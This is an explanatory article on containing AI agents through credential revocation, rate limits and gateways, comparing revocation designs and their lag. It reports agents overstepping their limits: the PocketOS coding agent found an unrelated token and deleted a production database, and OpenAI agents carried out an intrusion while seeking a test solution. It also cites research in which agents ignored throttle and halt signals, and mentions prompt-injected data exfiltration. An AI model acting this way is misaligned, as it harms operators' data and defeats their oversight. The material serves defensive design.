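# Kill switches and rate limits on AI agents' credentials: what they contain and what they do not

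## Agents, credentials and the two controls

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through other software. Each action is a tool call, which is a single request to an outside function, such as reading a customer record or issuing a refund. The person or organisation that runs the agent, called the operator, gives it a credential, which is a key or token that the agent sends with each tool call to show it has permission. The operator can withdraw that permission later.

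Two common controls act on the credential. A kill switch makes the service that checks calls refuse all further calls under one credential, while the operator's other systems keep running. A rate limit caps how many calls the service accepts under a credential in a given period. Web companies used both on ordinary programs for years before language-model agents existed. Agents are harder to control this way because nobody writes down beforehand which calls an agent will make. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against known resources, with an agent, which chooses its tools while running and takes in untrusted text that can influence its next step.

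### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent can issue refunds, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent program, ordinary code under the operator's control, sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model's output contains a structured request with the refund tool's name, the order number and the amount. The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers who build on the company's Claude models, so no money moves until another program acts on the request.

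The agent program reads the request, attaches the credential and sends both over the network. Many agents do this under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the token in a header of every HTTP request and forbids putting it in the query string of the web address. Anyone who holds such a token can use it. Surapani's team point out that a service receiving a fixed API key, the simplest kind of credential, cannot tell whether a call comes from the intended agent or a compromised program, or whether an attacker's text provoked it.

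The request then arrives at the gateway, a service between the agent and its tools that checks each call and admits or refuses it. The MCP rules require the receiving server to validate the token and confirm that it was issued for that server. An invalid or expired token gets error 401, and a valid token that does not cover the action gets error 403. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for such a service, checks each call against lists of allowed and forbidden tools, applies an approval step and a rate limiter, and writes an audit entry. Once the operator has used the kill switch to mark the credential as cut off, every later call under it fails the token check.

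If the call passes, the gateway sends it to the refund system under a different credential. Dissanayaka (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that a server must never forward the caller's token to the systems behind it, and must obtain its own credential for those calls. The refund system therefore never receives the agent's credential and cannot refuse it. The cut-off has to happen at the gateway, and the gateway's own credential has to stay valid because other agents depend on it.

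The refund system replies to the agent program, which adds the reply to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model's output contains no tool request. Handling one broken lamp might take a record lookup, a refund and an email, each a separate call with its own check. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) treats credentials as "per-request input, not connection state", so a cut-off can work without the operator first closing a session. For the same reason, Dissanayaka advises servers to check the token on every call rather than store an earlier decision.

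Two kinds of tool call do not pass through the operator's gateway by default. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers for developers who enable them, without involving the operator's program. Tools that run as local programs on the agent's machine take their credentials from that machine's settings. MCP's authorization rules, which are optional, do not cover these local tools because they apply only to tools that an agent reaches over HTTP. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents a working gateway for agents, acknowledges that the gateway governs only the tools routed through it.

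### The switch, the limit and the log

The kill switch either allows or blocks all use of a credential. It blocks nothing until a person or an automatic rule triggers it.

The rate limit caps how fast an agent can act with its credential. It works from the first call, before anyone has noticed a problem, and applies equally to legitimate and harmful calls. It slows misuse, an effect known as velocity damping, but an agent that stays under the cap can continue the misuse for as long as its credential is valid.

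Neither control records what the agent did. A rate limiter only counts calls, so it counts thirty record lookups the same as thirty refunds. The operator also needs a log of each call with its arguments and result. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to apply access controls and limit the rate of tool calls, but it only recommends that clients keep logs. Because the client is part of the agent's own software, a log kept only there is controlled by the program whose conduct is in doubt. This is a good reason to keep a log at the gateway as well, as in Microsoft's specification.

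An operator could also ask the agent to slow down or stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested this with agents built on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers defined four signals that a computer system can show an agent: deny, throttle, warn, and halt mid-task. The throttle signal did not measurably slow the agents compared with no signal. The researchers tried the halt signal on three of the models, where compliance was weaker than at the point of access and varied by model. They concluded that reliably stopping a running agent "needs enforcement, not a request". The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may comply more often, but a control meant for a misbehaving agent should not depend on that agent's cooperation.

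### Four ways to stop an agent

"Stopping an agent" can mean ending its process, cutting off its model, revoking its credential or blocking its network access, and each of these leaves something running.

Ending the process means killing the agent program on its machine. The program makes no new calls, but its credential stays valid, so a restarted copy or anyone who has copied the key can still use it. Sub-agents, the helper agents that a main agent starts, may run elsewhere and, as Surapani and colleagues note, may hold their own credentials. Work that a tool has already accepted also continues.

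Gentler ways of stopping an agent are less dependable. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests used small scripted workflows with no model involved, so any failure came from the framework. An operator would expect no further actions to take effect once a run has stopped, but none of the six frameworks fully met that expectation. In one recurring failure, a tool running on its own thread completed its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

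Cutting off the model means withdrawing the agent program's access to the language model, for instance by disabling its account with the model's provider. The program will usually stall because nothing is choosing its next step. But it still holds its credential, and it can finish calls the model had already requested or run scripts the model wrote earlier. It may also fall back on another model. CrowdStrike, a large security company, sells a gateway that carries prompts and responses between an agent and its model, rather than calls between the agent and its tools. The company acknowledges in its announcement that tools that watch only the network "go blind" when an agent uses a model on its own machine.

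The kill switch revokes the agent's credential. The agent program and its model keep running, and keep costing money, but the gateway refuses their calls. In *Optional Traps* (2026), researchers set a group of agents to attack a gateway on a test system and planted a fake key as bait. The gateway revoked three agents' credentials as soon as each agent used the key. Those agents then sent 58 more requests, some of them minutes later. The gateway refused all 58, and the other agents kept their access. Three agents on one test system are thin evidence of how often revocation works in practice, but they illustrate how a revoked agent normally keeps running and sending requests.

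Revocation blocks only requests that go through the gateway. The agent can still use any other credential it holds and any tool it can reach directly. Calls, queued jobs and delegated tasks that were under way before the cut-off also continue.

Blocking network access stops new traffic from the agent's machine, including calls that would have gone around the gateway. The agent can still change files on that machine, and a local model can keep directing it. The credential remains valid from any other machine, and jobs already queued at a remote service continue to run. If several agents share the machine, the block affects all of them. *aiAuthZ* describes a permanent and more selective arrangement, in which the agent is on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway. If the gateway then refuses an agent's only credential, the agent has no other way out.

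Of the four, only revocation removes an agent's authority wherever copies of the program run, and it can do so without affecting other agents. It is therefore the natural choice for an operator who has to keep a service open. The other three are still useful, especially when the agent can do damage on its own machine.

### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

Early in 2026, a safety researcher at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw delete her inbox before she could stop it (Fortune, 2026). In a more serious case, OpenAI stated on 21 July that its own agents had carried out an intrusion at Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, the agents were looking for a solution to an internal test of hacking ability. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

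Two members of the US Congress responded to OpenAI's disclosure two days later by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to halt them. This kind of switch shuts down a whole AI system, which is a much larger step than refusing one agent's calls.

Vendors also use the same name for other things. JetStream Security's *JetStream Releases ‘AI Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Individual Agents*, a press release of 27 July, describes a reversible control that revokes one agent's access and leaves the others running. CrowdStrike followed on 3 November with a product that terminates an agent, blocks it from launching again and cuts its network access. At launch, the termination worked only at the company's gateway, with termination on the agent's own machine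 to follow "soon". Buyers have to ask which of the four acts a product performs, because they can't tell from the name.

Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga raised a different objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Parnes argued that stopping an agent is easier than identifying which one to stop, doing so in time, and proving afterwards what the agent did. The timings below support the point about identifying the agent in time.

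### A worked example

The shop's customer-service agent can do three things: issue refunds, read customer records and send email. It does all three under one credential, with these settings and timings:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest single refund | $50 |
| Rate limit | 30 calls a minute |
| Burst (calls admitted at once before the steady rate applies) | 10 calls |
| Detection time (first harmful call to the cut-off order) | 12 minutes |
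| Revocation lag (cut-off order until no checkpoint admits the credential) | up to 20 seconds |

The $50 ceiling applies to each refund separately. This credential has no budget, which would cap the total number of refunds or the total amount paid out. The rate limit covers all three tools together, so the agent can use a minute's allowance on refunds, lookups, emails or any mix of them.

Suppose the agent starts to misbehave at noon, perhaps because of a fault in its instructions or because a customer's message contains text that an attacker wrote to redirect it. The agent can do harm without making a forbidden call. One threat Surapani and colleagues list is a permitted read combined with a tool that can transmit data. This agent has both, so it can look up a customer's record and email the contents to a stranger, and the gateway will allow each step.

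Until someone notices at 12:12, the rate limit is the only one of the two controls that has any effect. That person orders the cut-off immediately, and the gateway refuses every call under the credential by 12:12:20 at the latest. Detection therefore takes at least 36 times as long as the cut-off, so a faster switch would barely shorten the episode. Refunds that the payment system accepted before the cut-off may still go through.

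The example also assumes that no other agent uses this credential. If a second agent did, the two would share the limit of 30 calls a minute, the gateway could not tell their calls apart by the credential, and the order at 12:12 would cut off both.

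## Giving each agent its own credential

A kill switch can be only as selective as the credential it acts on. Until August 2026, emergency revocation at GitHub, the code-hosting company, removed all of a user's credentials at once. An administrator can now revoke them by type, according to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, for example by deleting all of a user's personal access tokens and leaving their SSH keys working. Two agents that both run on that user's access tokens would still stop together.

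### Five agents on one key

Suppose the shop adds four more customer-service agents and gives all five the same key. One of them starts refunding orders that nobody complained about. When the operator revokes the key, all five agents stop, and the shop has no automated customer service until someone issues new keys to the other four.

The other four agents may suffer even before the cut-off, because all five agents share the key's limit of 30 calls a minute. An even split would give each agent six calls, but the faulty agent can use all 30. If the operator raises the limit to 150 to restore each agent's original 30, the faulty agent can use all 150.

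The gateway's log lists every refund under the same key. Network addresses might help identify the faulty agent if the five run on separate machines. A name that the agent program adds to its own requests is weak evidence, because a hijacked program can send any name.

Agents often share credentials. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which 43% said they used shared service accounts for agents and 31% said they let agents run under a human user's identity. Only 36% gave agents their own identity, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, which covers the same survey. The categories overlap, and Aembit, a company that sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The most common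 way to contain an agent was to disable its identity or revoke its tokens (49%). Doing this to a shared account also stops everything else that uses the account, and doing it to an employee's login locks out the employee.

Six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend giving every agent a separate identity with its own keys. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), also tells operators to keep a registry of agents and refuse any key that is not in it. Separate keys also let an operator see which agent is stuck in a loop and running up charges, according to Shanti Greene, a data scientist at AnswerRocket quoted in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*.

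### Per agent, per task or per user

An operator can divide credentials more finely than one per agent:

| One credential for each | Revoking it stops | The rate limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Group of agents | Every agent in the group | The group's combined calls |
| Agent | All of that agent's work | All of that agent's calls |
| Task | One job, while the agent's other jobs continue | The calls made for that job |
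| User-and-agent pair | One agent's work for one person | The calls that agent makes for that person |

One credential per agent is a sensible minimum. A credential per task lets the operator stop a single job that has gone wrong, and it can expire when the job ends. But if the agent itself is faulty, the operator has to find and revoke the credentials for all its jobs. An agent working on ten jobs at once could also make 300 calls a minute if each credential allows 30. Surapani and colleagues favour combining a lasting identity record for the agent with short-lived, narrow credentials. The gateway can then refuse one job or the whole agent, and can count calls at both levels.

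A separate credential for each pair of user and agent suits an assistant that several employees share. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes a token that names the user in one field and the agent in another. Many services today log an agent's call as if the user had made it. With both names in the token, the log shows who gave permission and which agent acted, and the operator can withdraw one employee's permission without affecting the others.

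The operator also has to decide what the credential allows. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary permission such as "send email" does not specify a recipient, so they recommend checking the arguments of each call as well as the choice of tool. In the shop, the gateway could allow refunds only on the order under complaint, and email only to the address on that customer's record. The email rule would block the theft of customer records described earlier. Both rules depend on which complaint the agent is handling, and a per-task credential can carry that information to the gateway.

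An agent's permissions can also grow without anyone changing its credential. If a tool server adds a payment function, an agent with access to the whole server can then make payments. Surapani's team therefore wants new tools to require fresh approval.

### Who may issue new credentials

An agent that can obtain new credentials can bypass both the rate limit and the kill switch. If the customer-service agent could create its own keys, ten keys would allow it 300 calls a minute, and an operator who revoked one would leave nine working. The agent need not be malicious, because programmers often write software to request a new token when a service rejects the old one, and such software would undo the cut-off automatically.

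Open registration creates the same weakness. South describes how servers using the Model Context Protocol could let any program register and receive credentials, with no link to an accountable person or company. Blocking one registration achieves little if the program can register again under a new identifier.

An agent with short-lived credentials must renew them, so it needs a way to prove its identity to the issuer. Surapani and colleagues recommend that this proof should only identify the program, and that the issuer should check the user, the policy and the requested call before granting any power to act. A kill switch must then stop the issuer from giving the agent new tokens and stop the gateway from accepting the old ones. The rate limit must count each agent's calls across all its tokens.

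The Australian Signals Directorate guidance adds that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. If agents pass on permissions without specific approval, each grant should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

### Who holds the tool's key

The payment company behind the shop's refund tool issues its own key. If the agent holds that key, it can call the payment company directly, and the gateway's kill switch has no effect on those calls. The operator has to revoke the key with the company that issued it, as Greene advises in the IT Brew article. If the agent also holds keys for the customer database and the email service, the operator may have to follow a different procedure with each of three providers.

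Responders also have to know that the keys exist. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) draws on his experience running the incident response team at Amazon Web Services. He warns that keys created for AI systems can be missing from the inventories responders use, leaving responders unable to work out how to revoke those keys. He recommends giving every such key a human owner and a revocation procedure the team has already tested.

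If the gateway holds the providers' keys, as in the refund call traced earlier, one change at the gateway ends the agent's access to all three services. South notes that a gateway can also work with older services by exchanging a detailed agent token for the simple API key they expect.

A component other than a gateway can hold the key. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a "wallet", a separate program that signs requests for the agent and never shows the key to the language model, so text planted by an attacker can't make the model reveal it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping keys in hardware, with a separate key for each service. Both designs protect the key from theft, but a hijacked agent can still use the key through the wallet or the hardware. The operator therefore needs a switch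 at whichever component holds the key.

Central storage has drawbacks. An attacker who breaks into the gateway may gain every key it holds. The payment company also receives all the shop's refund requests under one credential, so its records don't show which agent issued each one. The operator has to rely on the gateway's log to tell the agents apart.

### Complete mediation

Both controls depend on complete mediation, which means that every action with an outside effect must pass through the check. An agent with a second route to the payment company could bypass both.

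An incident in April 2026 shows how an agent can find such a route. A coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, ran into a credential problem during a routine task. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent searched for another token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it allowed every operation at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent used it to delete the production database and the backups stored in the same place with a single API call. PocketOS later recovered its data.

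Revoking the agent's own credential would not have disabled that token. A rate limit would not have helped either, because a single call did the damage. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirmed that the agent had found a long-lived token on disk and received the same response an ordinary deployment script would have. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours.

Removing stray keys from the agent's machine closes the route that the PocketOS agent took, but common development practice puts keys there. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks steer developers towards keeping API keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are settings that programs on the machine can read. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration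 file, read the computer's environment variables instead and leaked working passwords.

Isolating the agent makes it easier to keep its machine clean. The operator runs it in a container or on a separate machine that holds only the files the agent needs and none of the developers' own keys.

A network allowlist, which names the only addresses the agent's machine may contact, protects against keys the operator has missed. An agent that can't reach Railway can't use a Railway token directly. The strictest list contains only the gateway, as in the *aiAuthZ* design. Each additional address is another place where a stray key might work, so operators should treat every addition as an exception to the kill switch.

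Least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs, limits the damage when the other measures fail. If the PocketOS token had covered only web domains, the agent could not have used it to delete a database.

Agents that operate a web browser are harder to contain. South observes that they click through pages as a person would and so bypass the controls on API calls. If the browser is logged in as an employee, the agent acts with that employee's access. Isolation can keep the agent away from local files, but it can't separate emails the agent should send from those it shouldn't. The operator has to add a check on the browser's actions or restrict which sites it can open.

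### Credentials for sub-agents

When an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should get a narrower credential linked to its parent's. If the parent passed on its own credential, the two would share a key and have all the problems of the five agents above. In *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for systems with several agents, the parent makes a restricted copy of its token for each sub-agent and keeps the original.

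Subramanian and Sengupta illustrate the link with a holiday booking. The user gives a coordinating agent a token with a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator gives a flight agent a token limited to $1,500. In one version of the design, each token contains a reference to its parent. A booking service that receives the flight agent's token follows the references upwards and refuses the request if anyone has revoked a token in the chain. The user can therefore stop every agent by revoking the coordinator's token. Checking the chain adds a delay, which grows with the chain's length.

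Within one organisation, a central registry can do the same job. *xChk* (2026) describes a production system that searches for all the descendants of a deleted agent and revokes their API keys too.

South nevertheless calls revocation down such chains "largely unsolved". The difficulty comes from tokens that work offline. In some formats, the holder of a token can create a narrower one, and the receiving service can verify it, without either of them contacting the issuer. This suits agents that work across several organisations, because they don't depend on a common server. But the issuer has no list of the tokens further down the chain and no chance to reject them when they are used, so the sub-agents' tokens may continue to work after a user withdraws the main agent's access.

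Alternatively, each agent can request its sub-agent's token from a central server, which simplifies revocation but adds delay. South also describes the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending security notices such as revocations between services. It can help only where services along the chain support it. Because a notice may arrive late, South recommends limiting how many times an agent can use each credential.

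Later designs reduce the problem by giving up some of the independence of offline tokens. One of them, which *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites, requires regular proof that the parent agent is still active. Once the proofs stop, the sub-agents' credentials expire within a limited time.

Shared sub-agents complicate matters further. Suppose the shop's customer-service agent and its returns agent both delegate to the same refund agent. If the operator withdraws the customer-service agent's delegation and the system cuts off everything below it, the returns agent loses a helper it is still entitled to use. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more exact rule. Let reach(G) be the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point by valid delegations in the network G. Withdrawing a delegation e should then cut off only these agents:

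reach(G) − reach(G without e)

The refund agent is still connected through the returns agent, so it keeps working. Liu and colleagues tested the rule on replayed workflows from LangGraph, an agent framework. In 13 of 25 test set-ups, at least one sub-agent had more than one parent. The rule preserved access in all 320 cases where cutting the whole branch would have stopped a sub-agent that another parent still authorised. The figures come from test workflows, so they don't show how often companies share sub-agents.

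The system has to calculate the combined effect of simultaneous withdrawals. Suppose the operator withdraws both delegations to the refund agent at once. Neither withdrawal alone would disconnect the agent, so a system that works out each one separately and adds the results would leave it running. Liu's team also leave open how to deliver revocations promptly to other organisations, which was the core of South's concern.

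Their rule suits an orderly withdrawal better than an emergency. In an emergency, the refund agent might still be carrying out harmful instructions from the customer-service agent, now under the returns agent's authority. To prevent this, the operator can give the refund agent a separate credential for each parent and have the gateway tie each job to the parent that requested it. If the refund agent itself may be compromised, the operator should revoke all its credentials, even though the returns agent will lose the refund agent's help.

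## Building a switch that cuts off one credential without a restart

Giving each agent its own credential helps only if a running gateway stops accepting a credential once the operator withdraws it. The simplest gateways don't, because they load the list of valid keys from a configuration file into memory when they start and check each call's key against that copy. If the operator deletes the faulty agent's key from the file at 12:12, the key stays in memory, and the gateway keeps admitting that agent's calls until someone restarts it.

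A restart disturbs every agent that uses the gateway. It breaks off calls in progress, so the payment company may complete a refund without the agent ever receiving the reply. It also clears any call counts the gateway keeps in memory, which gives every agent a fresh burst allowance. Busy services run several copies of the gateway, and the deleted key keeps working until the last copy has restarted. Some servers can reload the file on command, which avoids the broken calls, but the operator still has to change the file and send the command to every copy.

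### A status record for each credential

A better design keeps the status of each credential in a shared database, which the gateway reads on every call. The operator cuts an agent off by changing one field. The change reaches all copies of the gateway and leaves the other agents' records alone. In outline, the check looks like this:

```
for each tool call:
    if the token's signature or expiry date is bad:  refuse
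    record = read status of this credential
    if the read failed or timed out:                 refuse
    if there is no record:                           refuse
    if record.status is not "active":                refuse
    forward the call to the tool
```

Because the last test requires the status "active", the gateway refuses a credential whose status someone has misspelt, and people notice the refusal and fix the mistake. A gateway that refused only credentials marked "revoked" would let that credential through.

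The gateway should check the credential's status immediately before it forwards a call. If it checks only when the call arrives and then holds a large refund for human approval, an approval given ten minutes later could release the refund even though the operator has since cut off the agent. The token issuer must read the same status record.

### Suspension and revocation

The status field needs at least two values that block a credential, "suspended" and "revoked". An authorised person can change a suspended record back to "active", and the agent resumes with the same key. Revocation is final, so the database should reject any attempt to change "revoked" back to "active", and the agent can return only with a new credential.

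Suspension suits an unexplained alarm because a mistake loses only minutes of work. It is the wrong choice once someone may have copied the key, since lifting the suspension would restore the thief's access along with the agent's. An operator who is unsure can suspend first, then investigate and decide whether to revoke. A suspension should not end automatically after a set time, because the agent would then resume without anyone deciding that it was safe.

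### Lookups, caches and pushed messages

A lookup on every call gives the shortest revocation lag. If the gateway reads from the main database, it refuses the first call it checks after the revocation. Large services often read from replicas, copies that receive changes a little later. The lag is then at most P, the longest propagation delay.

Each lookup takes time and adds load, so many gateways cache the answer, which means they store it and reuse it for a fixed period C. To find the worst case, suppose the operator's order reaches the main database at time 0 and every replica has it by time P. A gateway could read the old status from a replica just before P and reuse it for another C seconds. It would admit its last call just before P + C, so:

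revocation lag ≤ C + P

The shop's lag of up to 20 seconds could come from a 15-second cache and 5 seconds of propagation. The cache would reduce the customer-service agent's lookups from 30 a minute to about four. A shop with five agents hardly needs the cache, since an ordinary database can easily handle 150 lookups a minute, but dropping it would shorten the lag by only 15 seconds.

The formula holds only if the cache period starts when the gateway sends its query. Some caches restart the period each time a program uses the stored answer. The shop's agent can make a call every two seconds, so with such a cache the stored "active" answer would not expire while the agent stayed busy, and the cut-off would not take effect.

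The database can also push a message that makes each gateway discard its stored answer, which cuts the lag to the delivery time, often less than a second. A disconnected gateway misses the message, so the cache still needs an expiry time, and the guaranteed maximum lag remains C + P. A gateway may also discard its answer, then read the old status from a replica that has not yet updated and store it again. A version number in the message prevents this, because the gateway can reject any record older than that version.

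### What the OAuth standards provide

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard in which an authorization server issues access tokens and other services accept them. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules build on it. Two additions to OAuth 2.0 deal with withdrawn tokens.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015; RFC 7662) specifies a standard form of the status lookup. The gateway sends the token to the authorization server, which replies with an "active" field set to true or false. The server has to check expiry, revocation and any other condition that applies. The reply for an inactive token should give no reason, so the gateway can't tell a suspended credential from an expired one. Staff who need the reason have to look in the authorization server's records.

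Richer allows gateways to cache the reply, though never past the token's expiry, and warns that a revoked token can still work while the reply is cached. Highly sensitive services can turn caching off. The standard sets no rule for a gateway that can't reach the authorization server.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) lets a program report that it no longer needs a token, for instance because its user has logged out. The request must come from the program that received the token, which makes it poorly suited to an emergency in which that program is misbehaving. Under the standard, authorization servers may also cancel tokens without such a request, but it doesn't define a command for ordering this, so operators depend on whatever administrative function their server offers.

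If an operator scripts the standard revocation request using the agent program's own login, a success reply doesn't confirm that the intended token was revoked. The server returns code 200 both for a token it has revoked and for one it doesn't recognise, so a responder who pastes in the wrong string will still see a success code.

The operator also has to choose which token to revoke. Many agents hold a short-lived access token, which they send with each call, and a longer-lived refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens. If the operator revokes only the access token, the refresh token may stay valid, and the agent can then use it to get a new access token. Revoking the refresh token prevents this, but support for revoking access tokens is optional, and on servers without it the agent's current access token works until it expires.

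Neither standard is a complete kill switch. A revocation request changes the authorization server's record, but it stops the agent only at gateways that check that record, through introspection or another lookup.

### Signed tokens that gateways check offline

Many gateways accept self-contained tokens, which they can check without looking anything up. Each token carries the agent's permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The gateway verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and compares the expiry time with its own clock. This is fast and works without a connection to the issuer, but revoking a token changes nothing in it, so the gateway keeps accepting it until it expires.

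The revocation lag is therefore the token's remaining life. If the issuer created the token at time s with a life of L, and the operator orders the cut-off at time t, then:

revocation lag = s + L − t

The worst case is L, when the order comes just after the agent has received a new token. If the order comes at a random moment, the average is half of L. A slow gateway clock adds its error to the total. Any delay before the order reaches the issuer also adds to the total, because the agent can renew its token in the meantime.

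Subramanian and Sengupta favour a service that can confirm a token's validity, and accept the extra delay because most agents have a network connection anyway. The alternative is to shorten L. A one-minute token limits the lag to about a minute, but each agent must contact the issuer every minute. The effect is much like letting gateways cache a validity check for a minute.

A denylist lets the operator use longer-lived tokens. It contains the identifiers of revoked tokens that have not yet expired, and each gateway downloads it every D seconds. A revocation therefore takes effect within D seconds plus the propagation delay. The list stays short because the operator can remove entries once the tokens expire. One entry can also cover many tokens, for example every token issued to an agent before 12:12.

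A denylist permits any credential that isn't on it, so a gateway that fails to download the new list will keep admitting a revoked agent without any sign of trouble. The publisher can timestamp the list so that gateways can refuse all calls once their copy is too old.

When the issuer and the gateway belong to different organisations, they need an agreed format for revocation messages. In 2013 Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that immediate revocation of self-contained tokens required an exchange between servers that nobody had yet standardised. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) now defines such messages for the Shared Signals Framework, the standard for security notices described earlier. The sender uses one of them to report that it has revoked a session. If that message never arrives, the token keeps working until it expires.

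In the comparison of designs below, C is the cache period, P is the propagation delay, L is the token's lifetime and D is the interval between denylist downloads.

| Design | Worst-case revocation lag | Cost per call | If the central service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key list read at start-up | Until the last gateway restarts | None | Running gateways continue |
| Lookup on every call | P | One lookup | Gateway must refuse or admit every call |
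| Cached lookup | C + P | One lookup every C seconds per credential | Stored answers last up to C, then the same choice |
| Pushed invalidation with a cache | C + P, but usually the delivery time | Same as a cached lookup | Messages stop, and stored answers last up to C |
| OAuth introspection | P, or C + P with a cache | One query, or one every C seconds | Same choice as for a lookup |
| OAuth revocation request | Depends on how the gateway checks tokens | None | The order fails, and the operator must repeat it |
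| Signed token without a lookup | L, plus any delay at the issuer | Signature check | Tokens work until they expire, and agents can't renew them |
| Signed token with a denylist | D + P, or the token's remaining life if shorter | Signature check and a local search | New revocations don't arrive |
| Signed token with CAEP messages | L if a message is lost, but usually the delivery time | Signature check and a local search | Messages don't arrive, and tokens work until they expire |

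### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI runs a cached lookup on a large scale in a system called Control Room. It announced the system on 9 November 2026, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, such as training experiments and evaluations, but not ChatGPT or the models OpenAI serves to customers.

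*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room can stop a single job. Each new job requests a unique identifier from Control Room. The job sends this identifier with every request to an inference engine, the software that runs a model, and the engine checks whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a researcher or an automatic monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. Every engine then rejects that job's requests, for any model, while other jobs continue as normal (Clubic, *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*).

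The identifier thus works as a credential with a kill switch. The maximum lag, C + P in the notation above, is 35 seconds, which OpenAI attributes to the cache that handles the volume of requests. According to NDTV, the company said in its announcement that it was "working to drive this number down to zero". Shortening the cache period would help, but to get close to zero OpenAI would have to check every request centrally or push each stop order reliably to every engine.

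OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers constantly write and change the code of their own jobs. A stop function inside that code could contain a bug or disappear in the next edit. The company also has far fewer inference programs to protect.

According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, Control Room stops model output, but the job's own program may keep running. The program's credentials remain valid, as they do for any agent cut off only from its model. Operators whose agents can reach outside services also need a switch on the tool calls.

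The 35-second count also starts only when Control Room receives the order. In September, before the announcement, about two and a half hours passed between an alert about an OpenAI training run and the run's manual shutdown. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, which has published no independent test of it.

### Okta's manual switch

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and identities, uses the term "kill switch" for something quite different. Its support documentation describes a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server. Once all three are off, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them.

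The documentation lists no automatic trigger in any current release, though Okta plans to add one. Until then, Okta advises customers to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the staff who respond.

With one-hour tokens, an administrator who completes all three steps but forgets the revocation could leave an agent working for almost another hour. Even an explicit revocation won't stop the agent at a gateway that only checks signatures. The third step, disabling an authorization server, could also stop other agents that use the same server from obtaining tokens. Customers who want to stop one agent at a time need to know beforehand which agents share a server.

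### Credentials that need a heartbeat

The designs so far depend on news of the revocation reaching the gateway, or on the token running out. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, sets out a design of the kind mentioned earlier, in which sub-agents' credentials expire once their parent stops proving that it is active. It works as follows:

1. The parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, at a fixed interval and sends it to its sub-agents.
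2. A sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the combination with its own key.
3. The receiving service checks both signatures and refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old.
4. To cut off all the sub-agents, the operator stops the parent's heartbeats.

The service needs only the parent's public key and a reasonably accurate clock. Deochake proves that the revocation lag is at most the maximum accepted age of a heartbeat, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus the clock error:

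lag ≤ W + Δ + ε

The recommended interval Δ is 10 seconds. With a maximum age W of 30 seconds, the worst-case lag is 40 seconds, ignoring clock error. The lag can exceed W by one interval because the service counts whole intervals, so a heartbeat from interval 0 remains acceptable through interval 3, which ends 40 seconds after interval 0 began. The longest lag in Deochake's test was 39.2 seconds.

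The paper's headline result is a 90-fold improvement over OAuth 2.0. That figure comes from dividing 3,600 seconds, the life of a one-hour token that the receiving service never checks with the issuer, by 40 seconds. The improvement is 7.5-fold over the five-minute certificates that Deochake also considers, and there is none over the shop's cached lookup, whose 20 seconds is half as long. The paper's comparison table lists a lag of 15 to 60 minutes for introspection, but a gateway that follows Richer's standard and queries on every call would detect a revocation almost at once.

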